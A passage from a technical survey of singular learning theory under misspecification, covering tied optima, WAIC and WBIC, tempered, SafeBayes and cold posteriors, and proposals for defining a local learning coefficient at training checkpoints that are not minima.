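For two optima, μ is the average amount by which the better one beats its own expectation, divided by √n, and it equals σ/√(2π). The coefficient λ̂ is an average of the local learning coefficients, weighted by how often each optimum is best.

Their example is a regression on inputs between −2 and 2. The true function climbs from 0 to 1, stays at 1 over the middle half of the range, then descends to 0. The model is a single sigmoid, σ(ax + b), which can rise or fall but not both. It can therefore fit the climb and the plateau, or the plateau and the descent. The two fits are equally good by symmetry, with optima at (a, b) = (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71).

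Nagayasu and Watanabe tested the formula with noise of standard deviation 0.2 and sample sizes from 100 to 600, averaging over at least 10,000 simulated data sets at each size. The measured free energy followed the prediction, apart from a roughly constant difference that the formula does not include. In this setting μ is about 1.8, so the √n term is about 18 nats at n = 100 and 43 at n = 600, while the log n term, with λ̂ = 1, is only 4.6 and 6.4.

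The expected loss of the averaged prediction on fresh data is L(w₀) − μ/(2√n), again lower than that of any single parameter. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute this to the posterior concentrating near whichever optimum fits the sample better. That explains the better fit to the sample but does not explain an advantage on fresh data, where both optima have the same expected loss.

The advantage comes from samples in which the two optima nearly tie. The lead of one over the other is spread over a range of about σ√n nats, so it falls within a few nats of zero with probability of order 1/√n. In those samples the posterior gives both optima substantial weight, and because the logarithm is concave, the mixture has a lower expected loss than either. Integrated over all leads, the gain is σ²/2. Multiplying this by the lead's probability density near zero, 1/(σ√(2πn)), gives exactly μ/(2√n). In almost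 all other samples the posterior concentrates on one optimum and there is no gain. A network trained to a single set of weights never has this advantage.

### Sampling noise against λ

Suppose two regions have equal population loss, σ is 1, and the simpler region's learning coefficient is lower by 10. With a million samples, log n is 13.8, so the lower coefficient gives the simpler region an advantage of 138 nats. But the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of σ√n, or 1,000 nats, so the posterior ends up in the simpler region for only about 55% of datasets. As n grows, this share falls towards 50%.

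In a realizable model, all global optima give the same distribution, so the noise between them cancels on every sample. The same 138 nats would then determine which region is favored almost every time. The earlier rule for choosing between regions of equal fit by λ therefore holds only when the regions' best parameters make the same predictions, rather than just having equal loss.

The difference in λ needed to overcome the noise depends on n and on how differently the two optima predict. The table gives the difference in λ that equals one standard deviation of the noise.

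| Samples n | log n | √n | Difference in λ if σ = 0.1 | Difference in λ if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 9.2 | 100 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 10⁶ | 13.8 | 1,000 | 7.2 | 72 |
| 10⁸ | 18.4 | 10,000 | 54 | 540 |
| 10¹² | 27.6 | 1,000,000 | 3,600 | 36,000 |

Large networks have so many parameters that differences in λ could conceivably reach the thousands, so the noise may not always outweigh them at realistic sample sizes. But as the amount of data increases, the noise keeps growing relative to the effect of any fixed difference in λ.

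Exact ties are rare without a symmetry like the one in the sigmoid example. But a near tie behaves like an exact one until the difference in total loss, n times the loss gap, exceeds σ√n. For a gap of 0.001 nats and σ = 1, that takes a million samples.

Noise also changes the sample size at which the posterior jumps between regions of different loss. The rule in Watanabe's 2024 review compares nL(w_k) + λ_k log n across regions, where L is the population loss. The actual posterior depends on the empirical loss, and in a misspecified model, n times the difference in empirical loss between two regions fluctuates by order √n. In the earlier example, the posterior switched from region A to region B at around 55,000 samples. With σ = 1, one standard deviation of noise can move that switch to anywhere between about 34,000 and 86,000 samples.

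### WAIC and WBIC

Watanabe has devised two criteria for misspecified singular models. Users can compute both from training data without knowing q, λ or w₀. His proofs for both assume relatively finite variance.

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the loss on fresh data by adding a penalty to the training loss of the averaged prediction. The penalty is the variance of log p(X_i|w) over the posterior, averaged across the training points. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2018) proves that the expected value of WAIC matches the expected loss on fresh data, with an error that vanishes faster than 1/n. WAIC also agrees asymptotically with leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each point from all the others.

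WAIC and cross-validation also tend to make predictions look unusually good when a particular sample has made them unusually poor. This happens because the excess of the fresh-data loss over L(w₀) and the excess of the estimate over L_n(w₀) add up to 2λ/n, with a smaller error, so when one is larger, the other tends to be smaller.

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the free energy by averaging nL_n(w) over a posterior at inverse temperature β = 1/log n. Watanabe shows that WBIC and the free energy have the same leading terms, nL_n(w₀) + λ log n. He also shows that if the average is taken at two values of β that both shrink in proportion to 1/log n, the difference between the averages divided by the difference in 1/β converges to λ. The next term in WBIC is a random error of order √(λ log n). Watanabe bounds its variance for realizable models, but the bound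 does not carry over to misspecified ones.

The numerical experiment in Watanabe's work on unknown information sources uses a singular model but not a misspecified one. He fitted a product of two matrices, with inner dimension 6, to 200 noisy observations of an 8×8 matrix of rank 2, and repeated this 200 times. The mean excess loss on fresh data was 0.117. WAIC gave an estimate of 0.118, and the older Akaike criterion, which counts parameters, gave 0.150. For the free energy per sample, measured relative to the entropy, the asymptotic formula gave 0.48, WBIC 0.49 and BIC 0.64.

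Watanabe finds that in the curved Gaussian example, where the variance condition fails, WAIC still matches the expected loss on fresh data to order n^(−2/3), but λ/n does not. The sum of the posterior variances grows as n^(1/3), whereas it would approach a constant if the condition held. Continued growth could therefore indicate that the condition fails, but this sign is ambiguous in a large network, where the sum can also grow because more data keep constraining new directions.

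WBIC captures the n^(1/3) term in that example but not the logarithmic one. Even at inverse temperature 1/log n, the posterior eventually concentrates around a*, where the empirical loss is approximately quadratic. Estimating λ by comparing two temperatures then gives 1/2, the value for a regular one-parameter model. The true λ is 1/4, and the coefficient of log n in the free energy is 1/3.

Nagayasu and Watanabe leave the behaviour of both criteria for tied optima to future work. The near-tie argument suggests that WAIC stays correct on average to order 1/√n but can be very inaccurate in a nearly tied sample, where its variance penalty does not shrink with n. Cross-validation has a firmer guarantee because, for independent samples, its expected value is exactly the expected loss after training on n − 1 points, whether or not the variance condition holds.

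### Results from 2026

Recent work extends the theory in several directions but keeps some form of the variance condition. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, Wang and Yang (2026) derive bounds that apply to general losses, not only log-likelihoods. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the expected loss of parameters drawn from a data-dependent distribution, here a tempered posterior. Wang and Yang's bounds use λ in place of a parameter count. They also hold at finite n, which removes the need for unlimited data, one of the larger gaps between the theory and practice. Wang and Yang apply the bounds to matrix completion and ReLU networks.

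Misspecification is still a difficulty. Wang and Yang explain that bounds of order 1/n are available when the variance of the excess loss is at most a constant times its mean. Learning theorists call this a Bernstein condition, and for the log-likelihood loss it is essentially the condition of relatively finite variance. Without it, the classical bound shrinks only as n^(−1/2). Wang and Yang also assume that all the minimizers represent the same hypothesis, which excludes ties between different predictors.

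A scaling argument connects these rates to the two failures above. Suppose the variance of f is proportional to K^κ near the lowest loss. The signal, nK, then balances the noise, √n·K^(κ/2), when K is about n^(−1/(2−κ)). The standard condition is κ = 1, which gives a rate of 1/n. In the curved Gaussian example κ = 1/2, which gives n^(−2/3). Between tied optima the variance stays positive although K is zero, so κ = 0 and the rate is n^(−1/2). Nagayasu and Watanabe predict that this last rate is the slowest possible. The scaling argument supports their prediction, because a slower rate would require a negative κ, and the variance of f would then grow without limit as K goes to zero.

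*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The paper's other assumptions imply an analogue of relatively finite variance at global minima, but the paper has to assume this condition separately at local minima that are not global.

Work on neural networks assumes this condition. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) adds renormalizability to its assumptions for models that cannot match the data. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, states the free energy theorem under analyticity and what it calls a "mild variance bound". The bound is mild for realizable or regular models, which satisfy it automatically. A large language model is neither, and checking the bound for one would require knowing how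 the losses on individual tokens vary around an optimum that nobody has located.

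## Tempered posteriors as a response to misspecification

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power β before multiplying it by the prior, so its density is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)). Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and lowering β gives each data point less weight, which broadens the posterior. Statisticians have proposed powers below one as a remedy for misspecification, but in some experiments with neural networks, powers above one predicted better. Singular learning theory uses small powers for another purpose, to estimate the learning coefficient λ.

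### A regression in which ordinary Bayes fails

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple problem in which ordinary Bayes predicts badly. Each data point depends on a fair coin toss. On tails, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the output is 0.1(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise of variance 1/20. On heads, all the inputs and the output are exactly zero. The model is a standard linear regression that can use up to 50 inputs, with a prior over how many to include. It is misspecified only in assuming the same noise variance at every point. The model contains the true regression function, and its best distribution uses four inputs and a noise variance of 1/40, the average for the two kinds of point.

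Until about 100 samples, the squared error of ordinary Bayes was about three times the best achievable, because the posterior favored models with far too many inputs. It eventually recovered, but much later with 100 available inputs than with 50. When the noise variance really was constant, ordinary Bayes did very well and the extra inputs did no harm.

The points at zero cause the problem. Extra coefficients can fit the noise in the other points, which allows a lower estimate of the noise variance and so makes the exact zeros much more probable. This gain in likelihood can outweigh the loss from a badly wrong regression function.

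The averaged prediction was very good by log loss. After about 90 samples it had beaten the best single distribution in the model by more than 30 nats, an event to which the model and prior assign a probability below e^(−30). Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The averaged prediction's variance is small at zero and larger elsewhere, which no single member of the model can reproduce. Individual draws from the posterior predicted badly even by log loss. A trained network is one set of weights, so it resembles a single draw more than the averaged prediction.

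Grünwald and van Ommen deliberately chose the example to be difficult for Bayesian inference, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. The effect was smaller but still present when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero.

### Why a smaller power helps

Tempering acts on the log-likelihood ratio f(x,w) = log[p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)], where w₀ is the optimum and w is another parameter. In a realizable model E[exp(−f)] = 1, so on average no wrong parameter gains likelihood relative to the optimum. In a misspecified model this expectation can exceed 1, and over n samples it is raised to the nth power.

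In the earlier Gaussian model, with assumed variance 1 and true variance 4, E[exp(−f)] = exp(1.5w²). For w = 0.3 and 100 observations, the likelihood ratio in favor of the wrong parameter averages about 700,000, although it is only about 0.01 in a typical dataset. The average is high because the ratio is enormous in rare datasets. These do little harm with one parameter, and the ordinary posterior in this example concentrates on w = 0. But a model with many parameters has many wrong candidates, so the chance that at least one has a high ratio by luck is much higher.

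Tempering replaces the average with E[exp(−βf)], which for small f is about

1 − βE[f] + β²E[f²]/2.

This is at most 1 if β ≤ 2E[f]/E[f²]. Under Watanabe's condition of relatively finite variance, E[f] ≥ cE[f²], the bound therefore holds near the optimum for every β up to about 2c. In a realizable model c is about 1/2, so ordinary Bayes (β = 1) is just within the limit. In the Gaussian example c is about 1/8, which gives a limit of β = 1/4, the same value as an exact calculation.

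For log loss, relatively finite variance is the Bernstein condition. According to *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015), this condition suffices for fast convergence with bounded losses, even when the ideal predictor lies outside the model. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) adds that, for bounded excess losses, the condition holds exactly when some β > 0 gives E[exp(−βf)] ≤ 1 for every w. Where relatively finite variance fails, as on the curved Gaussian or between tied optima, no fixed power β satisfies this inequality for every w.

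### SafeBayes

Nobody knows c for a real problem, so Grünwald and van Ommen choose β from the data. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tries a grid of β values from 1 down to 1/256. For each β, it goes through the data in order, forms the tempered posterior from the points so far, and records the expected log loss of a single posterior draw on the next point. It then selects the β with the lowest total loss.

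β has to be chosen by the log loss of single draws from the posterior, because a single draw cannot benefit from hypercompression. Choosing β by the log loss of the averaged prediction, which amounts to the usual Bayesian method, tends to give a value near 1 and does not help, since the mixture's log loss was already good.

In a version of the experiment with polynomial inputs, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 at 100 samples and predicted well. In the main experiment it needed about twice as many samples as when the model was correct, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation had severe problems on the same data.

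The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. It requires bounded density ratios, which Gaussian regression does not have, and it applies to an average of the posteriors formed at successive sample sizes. SafeBayes also has to compute a posterior for every power on the grid after every data point, which would be impractical for a large network.

### Gibbs and fractional posteriors

*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) gives a different justification for modified posteriors. It updates beliefs about the parameter that minimizes an expected loss, without assuming that any likelihood is true. The paper requires that updating on two observations in turn give the same result as updating on both at once, and shows that the new distribution must then minimize the expected loss on the data plus the KL divergence from the prior. The solution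 is a Gibbs posterior, proportional to the prior times exp(−loss).

This argument does not fix the scale of the loss, because multiplying the loss by any positive weight preserves the consistency between updates. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, Bissiri and colleagues use a weight of 1 even for a misspecified model, which is ordinary Bayes. For other losses they offer several ways to set the weight. One equates the expected loss from a single observation with the expected loss from the prior. For squared error and a normal prior, this gives a weight of 1/(2s²), where s² is the variance of the data. In the Gaussian example s² is 4, so the weight is 1/8. The model's log loss contains half the squared error, so this weight is equivalent to β = 1/4.

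Another of their methods chooses β so that posterior intervals match frequentist confidence intervals, and it also gives β = 1/4 here. With a flat prior, the tempered posterior is centred on the sample mean with variance 1/(nβ), while the sample mean has variance 4/n. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the best parameter only about 67% of the time at β = 1, but 95% of the time at β = 1/4.

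Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, study posteriors formed by raising the likelihood to a power strictly between 0 and 1. They prove that such a posterior concentrates around the parameter closest to the truth in KL divergence if the prior puts enough mass near that parameter. The data need not be independent or identically distributed. The ordinary posterior also needs conditions that limit the complexity of the parameter space, and they give a counterexample showing that some such condition is necessary. In practice, these conditions tend to exclude heavy-tailed priors. *Bayesian sparse multiple regression for simultaneous rank reduction and variable selection* (2016) notes that even the prior-mass condition can be hard to verify.

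Their measure of distance from the optimum is −log E[exp(−βf)]/(1 − β), so it is nonnegative only when E[exp(−βf)], the average from the previous argument, is at most 1. A convex model, one that contains every mixture of its own distributions, meets this condition for every β below 1. The Gaussian example is not convex and meets it only for β up to 1/4. Neural networks are not generally convex in this sense either.

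The prior-mass condition connects these results to the learning coefficient. Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) measures the prior mass of the parameters whose excess loss is below a threshold ε. With a smooth positive prior, that mass is proportional to the volume V(ε), so its negative logarithm at ε = 1/n is λ log n.

### Averaged predictions and single draws

Once n is large enough for the asymptotic theory to apply, Watanabe gives the expected loss on fresh data at any fixed β, assuming relatively finite variance. To order 1/n it is

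- L(w₀) + ((λ − ν)/β + ν)/n for predictions averaged over the posterior
- L(w₀) + (λ/β + ν)/n for a single posterior draw.

At β = 1, the first expression reduces to the earlier L(w₀) + λ/n. For a regular model, λ = d/2 and ν is half the trace of IJ⁻¹, where I is the second-moment matrix of the individual gradients at w₀ and J is the Hessian. If the model is also realizable, I = J, so ν = λ and the averaged prediction has the same expected loss at every β.

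In the Gaussian example, J = 1 and I = 4 (the variance of the data), so λ = 1/2 and ν = 2. The table also includes data with variance 1, for which the model is correct, and data with variance 1/4, which are less noisy than the model assumes. Each entry is the expected loss minus L(w₀), multiplied by n.

| Variance of the data | ν | Averaged, β = 1/4 | Averaged, β = 1 | Averaged, β = 4 | Draw, β = 1/4 | Draw, β = 1 | Draw, β = 4 |
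|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 0.5 | 1.63 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1/4 | 0.125 | 1.63 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 2.13 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

For data of variance 4, lowering β from 1 to 1/4 reduces the loss of the averaged prediction from 0.5/n above L(w₀) to 4/n below it, but raises the loss of a single draw from 2.5/n above L(w₀) to 4/n above it. Averaging normal distributions whose means are spread around the sample mean gives a wider normal distribution, with variance 1 + 1/(nβ), which helps because the model's variance is too small. A single draw still has variance 1, and at lower β its mean is typically further from the best value.

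With a flat prior, 100 samples and an extreme power of β = 1/300, the averaged prediction has variance 4 and is within 0.005 nats of the true distribution on average. A single parameter drawn from the tempered posterior is about 1.5 nats worse than w₀. Tempering therefore improves the averaged prediction by spreading out the parameters rather than by finding better ones.

This seems to conflict with the regression experiment, where a lower power improved single draws, but the sample sizes differ. The formula for a single draw always decreases as β rises, so where it applies, SafeBayes should choose the largest power on its grid, β = 1. A lower power helps single draws only before the ordinary posterior has concentrated, when these asymptotic formulas do not yet hold. The posteriors of large networks may well not have concentrated, given how few data points these networks have per parameter.

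### Bounds at finite sample size

The finite-sample bounds of Wang and Yang assume independent data, a compact parameter space and a stronger form of the Bernstein condition. For constants M and b, every parameter w and every t between −1/(2b) and 1/(2b), they require

E[exp(t(f − K))] ≤ exp(t²MK/2),

where K is the excess loss, the mean of f. For small t, this limits the variance of f to MK, as relatively finite variance does. For larger t, it also limits how often f takes extreme values. If β is below both 2/M and 1/(2b), then with probability at least 1 − δ the average excess loss of posterior draws is at most

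2/(nβ(1 − βM/2)) × [λ log n − (m−1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C].

The constant C depends on the prior, M, and β, but not on n. The proof controls the loss only on average over the posterior, so it avoids covering numbers, which would introduce a dependence on the full parameter count.

In the Gaussian example M = 8, so the theorem covers powers below 1/4, the same limit as before. The factor in front is smallest at β = 1/8. At that power, with 10,000 samples, the λ log n term alone contributes 147/n, while the actual excess loss is about 6/n. The bound has the right general form but is about 25 times too large even before adding C.

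Ordinary Bayes, which uses a likelihood power of 1, often falls outside the permitted range, even for a correct model. Wang and Yang verify their condition for regression with squared loss, bounded predictions and light-tailed noise. If the predictions lie between −1 and 1 and the noise is standard normal, their constants require a power below 1/9. The regression result allows some misspecification because the noise need not be Gaussian, but the model must contain the true regression function.

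Their result for ReLU networks has the same restriction. It bounds λ by half the number of parameters in a smaller network that computes the true function. If a network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output computes that function, λ is at most 30.5, however large the trained network is. No comparable small network is known for language data.

The constant C can also matter more than λ. For recovering a 1,000 × 20 matrix of rank 2 from noisy entries, using factors of inner dimension 10, the paper's formula gives λ = 1,090, far below half the parameter count, which is 5,100. At a million samples, λ log n is about 15,000, but the paper's bound on C is on the order of a million if its unspecified numerical factor is about one. The overall bound depends mainly on λ only if C is much smaller than that or n is astronomically large.

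### Cold posteriors

Neural networks seemed to need the opposite of SafeBayes. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) sampled from the posteriors of deep networks and found that the ordinary Bayes posterior predicted worse than a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Sharpening the posterior improved its predictions significantly. Their main examples were an image classifier (ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10) and a network that classified film reviews. They sharpened the whole posterior, prior as well as likelihood, by raising it to the power 1/T, where the temperature T = 1/β is below 1. They call such a posterior "cold".

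One proposed explanation is that datasets such as CIFAR-10 are curated to contain images that people could label with confidence, so the labels are less noisy than the model assumes. This resembles the last row of the table, where ν is below λ and a power of 4 improves both averaged predictions and single draws. However, *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect.

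*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributes the cold posterior effect mainly to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more accurate sampler that requires a lot of computation, and found no such effect without augmentation. At T = 1 its Bayesian networks did better than ordinary training, and on the film reviews they also beat an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. Augmentation is hard to represent in the likelihood. The altered copies carry extra information, but if the loss averages over them, each image still counts as one observation, and a higher β could compensate.

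*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the cold posterior effect with each of these three factors on its own, which is evidence against a single cause. Another proposal, found in the title of a paper cited by *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), is that cold posteriors help only when the ordinary posterior underfits. The 2024 paper's own title raises the possibility of changing the prior instead.

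The experiment without augmentation is strong evidence that deep networks do not inherently need cold posteriors. The best power seems to depend on how well the assumed likelihood and prior match the data, and misspecification can raise or lower it.

### Robustness, prediction and estimating λ

These results involve three uses of temperature, and a good value of β for one can be a poor choice for another.

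- **Robustness.** A power below one protects against parameters that gain likelihood by luck. The safe range depends on the kind of misspecification, roughly through 2c, and need not shrink as n grows.
- **Prediction.** For averaged predictions the best power can be above or below one, depending on whether ν is smaller or larger than λ. For single draws in the asymptotic regime, higher powers are better.
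- **Estimating λ.** Here Watanabe uses β = 1/log n, which depends only on the sample size.

The last case uses a small power to isolate λ from the training loss. At a fixed β, the expected training loss of a posterior draw is L(w₀) + (λ/β − ν)/n. Subtracting L(w₀) and multiplying by nβ leaves λ − βν, and a small β shrinks the βν term. In the Gaussian example with variance 4, λ − βν is −1.5 at β = 1 and 0 at β = 1/4. At β = 1/log n with a million samples, it is 0.36, still well below the true value of 0.5.

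Measuring from the lowest loss on the sample instead of the loss at w₀ would give 0.5 at every β in this regular example. Watanabe warns against doing this in singular models, where the lowest loss on the sample can be much further below the loss at w₀.

Tempering with a fixed β does not change the learning coefficient λ, because λ is a property of the population loss near its minimum and is defined without reference to the posterior. Tempering replaces n with nβ in the free energy integral, and nβ determines how small a difference in loss the posterior can resolve. The complexity term becomes λ log(nβ) = λ log n + λ log β, and for fixed β the λ log β term does not grow with n.

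Tempering does change how much λ matters relative to fit. In the earlier comparison of regions A and B, the posterior began to favor the better-fitting B at around 55,000 samples. At β = 1/4, it would not favor B until around 220,000.

Tempering also reduces the effect of sampling noise. In the earlier example of two regions with equal population loss, the ordinary posterior favored the simpler region in only about 55% of datasets. Multiplying the log-likelihood by β shrinks the noise by the same factor but reduces the complexity term only slightly. The share therefore rises to about 69% at β = 1/4 and 94% at β = 1/log n, the value used to estimate λ.

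## Defining a learning coefficient at a point that is not a minimum

Tempering changes how much weight the data get, but λ is still defined at a minimum of the population loss. The parameters saved during training are typically not at a minimum. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) acknowledges this but still estimates the LLC at such parameters. Let v be a checkpoint and g the gradient of L at v. If g is not zero, the obvious ways of extending the LLC to v give exponents that carry no information about what the network has learned.

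### The obvious definitions

The simplest option is to keep the definition unchanged and measure the volume of parameters near v with L(w) < L(v) + ε. In the earlier example of early stopping, with loss w²/2 and v = 0.35, this volume does not shrink to zero as ε → 0. In general it tends to about half the volume of any small ball around v, the half where the loss is lower than at v, so the exponent is 0.

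Suppose we measure the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of L(v), above or below. At a minimum, the exponent of ε in this volume is the ordinary LLC. Where the gradient g is not zero, the parameters with loss exactly L(v) form a smooth surface of dimension d − 1, and the band around it has a thickness of about 2ε/|g|. The volume is therefore proportional to ε, and the exponent is 1 regardless of the number of parameters. This makes the exponent discontinuous in v. At a regular minimum with a million parameters it is 500,000, but an arbitrarily small step away it is 1. At tolerances far above the excess loss of v, the volume still scales with the larger exponent, which is a reason to measure at a finite ε.

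We could instead measure from the lowest loss in a small ball around v. This minimum is on the edge of the ball, roughly straight downhill from v, and the parameters with loss within ε of it form a thin cap of height about ε/|g|. A cap of height h in a d-dimensional ball has a volume proportional to h^((d+1)/2), so the exponent is (d + 1)/2. This counts every parameter, even those with no effect on the output, and it exceeds d/2, the largest value possible at an interior minimum. If we use a cube instead of a ball, and the gradient has a component along every axis, the lowest point is a corner and the exponent is d. The exponent therefore reflects the shape of the region we chose. It also depends on the region's size. In the w²/2 example, it drops from 1 to 1/2 once the radius reaches 0.35 and the interval includes the true minimum.

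A zero gradient is not enough for these definitions to apply. For example, the loss x² − y² has zero gradient at the origin, but the origin is a saddle, with higher losses along x and lower ones along y.

- The area with loss below ε tends to half of any disc around the origin, so the exponent is 0.
- The band of losses between −ε and ε has an area proportional to ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1 with multiplicity 2.
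- The lowest losses in a disc are at two points on its edge, and measuring from them gives 3/2, which is (d + 1)/2 again.

More generally, the band's exponent cannot exceed 1 at any point that has both higher and lower losses arbitrarily close to it.

A useful definition therefore has to change the loss, the data or the point. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* suggests that LLC estimates made during training may be estimates for a different function, one that has a critical point at the checkpoint. It leaves identifying that function to future work, and there are several candidates.

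### Behavioural divergence from the checkpoint

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the loss with a measure of how much the network's behaviour changes. Their behavioural loss is the squared difference between the outputs at w and at v, averaged over the training inputs. For language models they suggest the KL divergence instead, which gives

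D_v(w) = E_x[KL(p(·|x,v) ‖ p(·|x,w))],

where x is an input, such as the text so far, and p(·|x,v) is the checkpoint's prediction for what follows. D_v is zero at v and never negative, so v is a global minimum by construction. Write λ_B(v) for the exponent at which the volume of nearby parameters with D_v(w) < ε shrinks.

Bushnaq and colleagues' second reason for the change was that they wanted to count only the parameter alterations that leave the network's function unchanged. The ordinary LLC also counts alterations that produce a different function with the same average loss.

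Ji, Wang and Sun use the same divergence to study individual components of a language model, Pythia-1B, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They point out that if the correct answers were drawn from the checkpoint's own predictions, the excess loss would equal D_v. Behavioural divergence thus turns a misspecified, unconverged problem into a realizable one with v at a global optimum. Relatively finite variance then holds, and Watanabe's theorems apply if their other conditions are met.

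The drawback is that the definition no longer uses the true answers. The coefficient hardly depends even on the frequencies of the inputs. Ji and colleagues show that two input distributions give the same coefficient if the ratio between them stays within fixed positive bounds, so a rare input constrains λ_B as much as a common one.

They also prove that λ_B = k/2 if the matrix of derivatives of the predicted log-odds with respect to the parameters has the same rank k everywhere near v, which is a counterpart of Graziani's constant-rank result. In this case, λ_B is half the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the predictions.

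This result means that, in a network with analytic activations, λ_B would normally be the same at initialization, midway through training and at the end, which is the main weakness of the definition. The rank takes its largest possible value everywhere except on a set of zero volume. A random initialization lands in that set with probability zero, and there is no reason to expect a finite number of gradient steps to end in it.

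For polynomial networks, Graziani adds that a drop in rank at parameters without degenerate layers lowers the coefficient strictly below its generic value. The set of functions that a network can compute can have other singularities, such as points where two branches cross, but these leave λ unchanged as long as the rank stays full. ReLU networks are a partial exception to the general problem because a unit that never activates removes its parameters from the count over a whole region, but the analytic theory does not cover ReLU networks.

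Real networks also lack a clear gap between directions that matter and directions that do not. Ji and colleagues computed how the number of constrained directions in the components of Pythia-1B depends on the resolution of the measurement. Over a hundredfold increase in resolution at the upper end of their range, the number grew roughly as resolution to the power 0.6, with no sign of settling at a rank. Bushnaq and colleagues define an effective parameter count, 2λ_B(ε), at a chosen ε instead of taking the limit. They describe the choice of ε as an open problem.

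### Where behaviour and loss disagree

Both λ and λ_B exist at a minimum of the population loss, so we can compare them. Bushnaq and colleagues state that λ_B is always at least as large as λ, because keeping the same behaviour is stricter than keeping the same loss. This reasoning is correct for the parameters where the two functions are exactly zero, but the coefficients also depend on how fast the functions rise nearby.

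Watanabe's renormalizability condition compares these two functions. If it holds with constant A, every parameter near the optimum with excess loss below ε has behavioural divergence below ε/A. The low-loss set then fits inside a low-divergence set, so λ is at least λ_B. Bushnaq and colleagues claim the reverse inequality. Both inequalities can hold only when the coefficients are equal, as they are at a global optimum of a realizable model.

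The table lists four Gaussian models with variance 1, each at a minimum of its population loss. In every row, t is the distance of the parameter from that minimum, and the table gives only the leading term of each function.

| Mean of the model | Data | Excess loss | Behavioural divergence | λ | λ_B | Watanabe's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, at w = 0 | mean 0, variance 4 | t²/2 | t²/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | holds |
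| w³ − 3w + 3, at w = 1 | mean 0, variance 1 | 3t² | 4.5t⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | holds |
| (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)), at a = 0 | centred on the origin | t⁴/2 | t²/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | fails |
| (cos a, sin a), at any a | centred on the origin | 0 | t²/2 | 0 | 1/2 | fails |

The second row is a counterexample to the claim that λ_B is never smaller. The model predicts a mean of 1 where the data have a mean of 0, and near this minimum any change in w can only raise the prediction, by about 3t². Because the prediction is already too high, the loss rises in proportion to this increase, while the divergence rises with its square.

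The third row is Watanabe's curved-mean example, in which λ is 1/4 by population loss and 1/2 by behaviour. In the fourth row, the extreme case, moving the mean around a circle centred on the data changes the predictions but never the loss, so λ by population loss is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues' concern is justified here, and λ_B is the better count of parameters that affect the predictions.

So if λ_B exceeds λ at a minimum, Watanabe's condition fails there, and λ no longer has its usual relation to the free energy. For a misspecified language model, nobody knows which coefficient is larger, even at a minimum.

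### Simplified data

A less drastic option is to keep the loss and look for a simpler data distribution for which v is already a minimum. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) construct candidate distributions for text. They treat the probabilities of continuations given contexts as a linear map and apply singular value decomposition, which splits the map into patterns, or modes, ranked by strength. For certain two-token phrases, the strength is the square root of the phrase's probability. They then discard all modes below a cut-off and take the nearest valid probability distribution, which keeps the main patterns but loses much of the fine detail.

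If a network has learned the strong modes and none of the weak ones, its checkpoint v could be a minimum of the loss on the simplified data. Chen and Murfet prove that, under certain conditions, sampling-based estimates are nearly the same on the simplified data and the real data, but they do not prove that v is a minimum of the loss on either. They say it is more reasonable to expect a minimum for the simplified data, but that this does not completely resolve the question.

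A two-parameter model illustrates when the idea works. Let the model's mean be ab, with variance 1, and let the data have mean s, which plays the role of a weak pattern. At a = b = 0 the model has not learned the pattern. Relative to that point, the loss is

−s·ab + a²b²/2,

which close to the origin is a saddle like x² − y². Removing the pattern from the data sets s to zero. The loss becomes a²b²/2, the origin becomes a minimum, and the coefficient is 1/2 with multiplicity 2. So for a network sitting on a plateau between one learned pattern and the next, simplifying the data can turn a saddle into a minimum with a meaningful coefficient.

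The hard case is a pattern the network has half learned. Suppose a = b and ab = s/2. If the data contain the pattern, the gradient pushes ab up towards s, and if they don't, an equal and opposite gradient pushes ab down towards zero, so the checkpoint is a minimum for neither dataset. It is a minimum for data with mean s/2, but that mean is the network's own prediction, and using the network's predictions as data is the same as using behavioural divergence.

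A large model learns many patterns at different speeds, so at almost any moment some will be half learned. We therefore can't expect any cut-off that either keeps or discards each mode entirely to make v an exact minimum. The simplified-data definition looks most plausible when learning happens in well-separated stages.

### A localizing penalty

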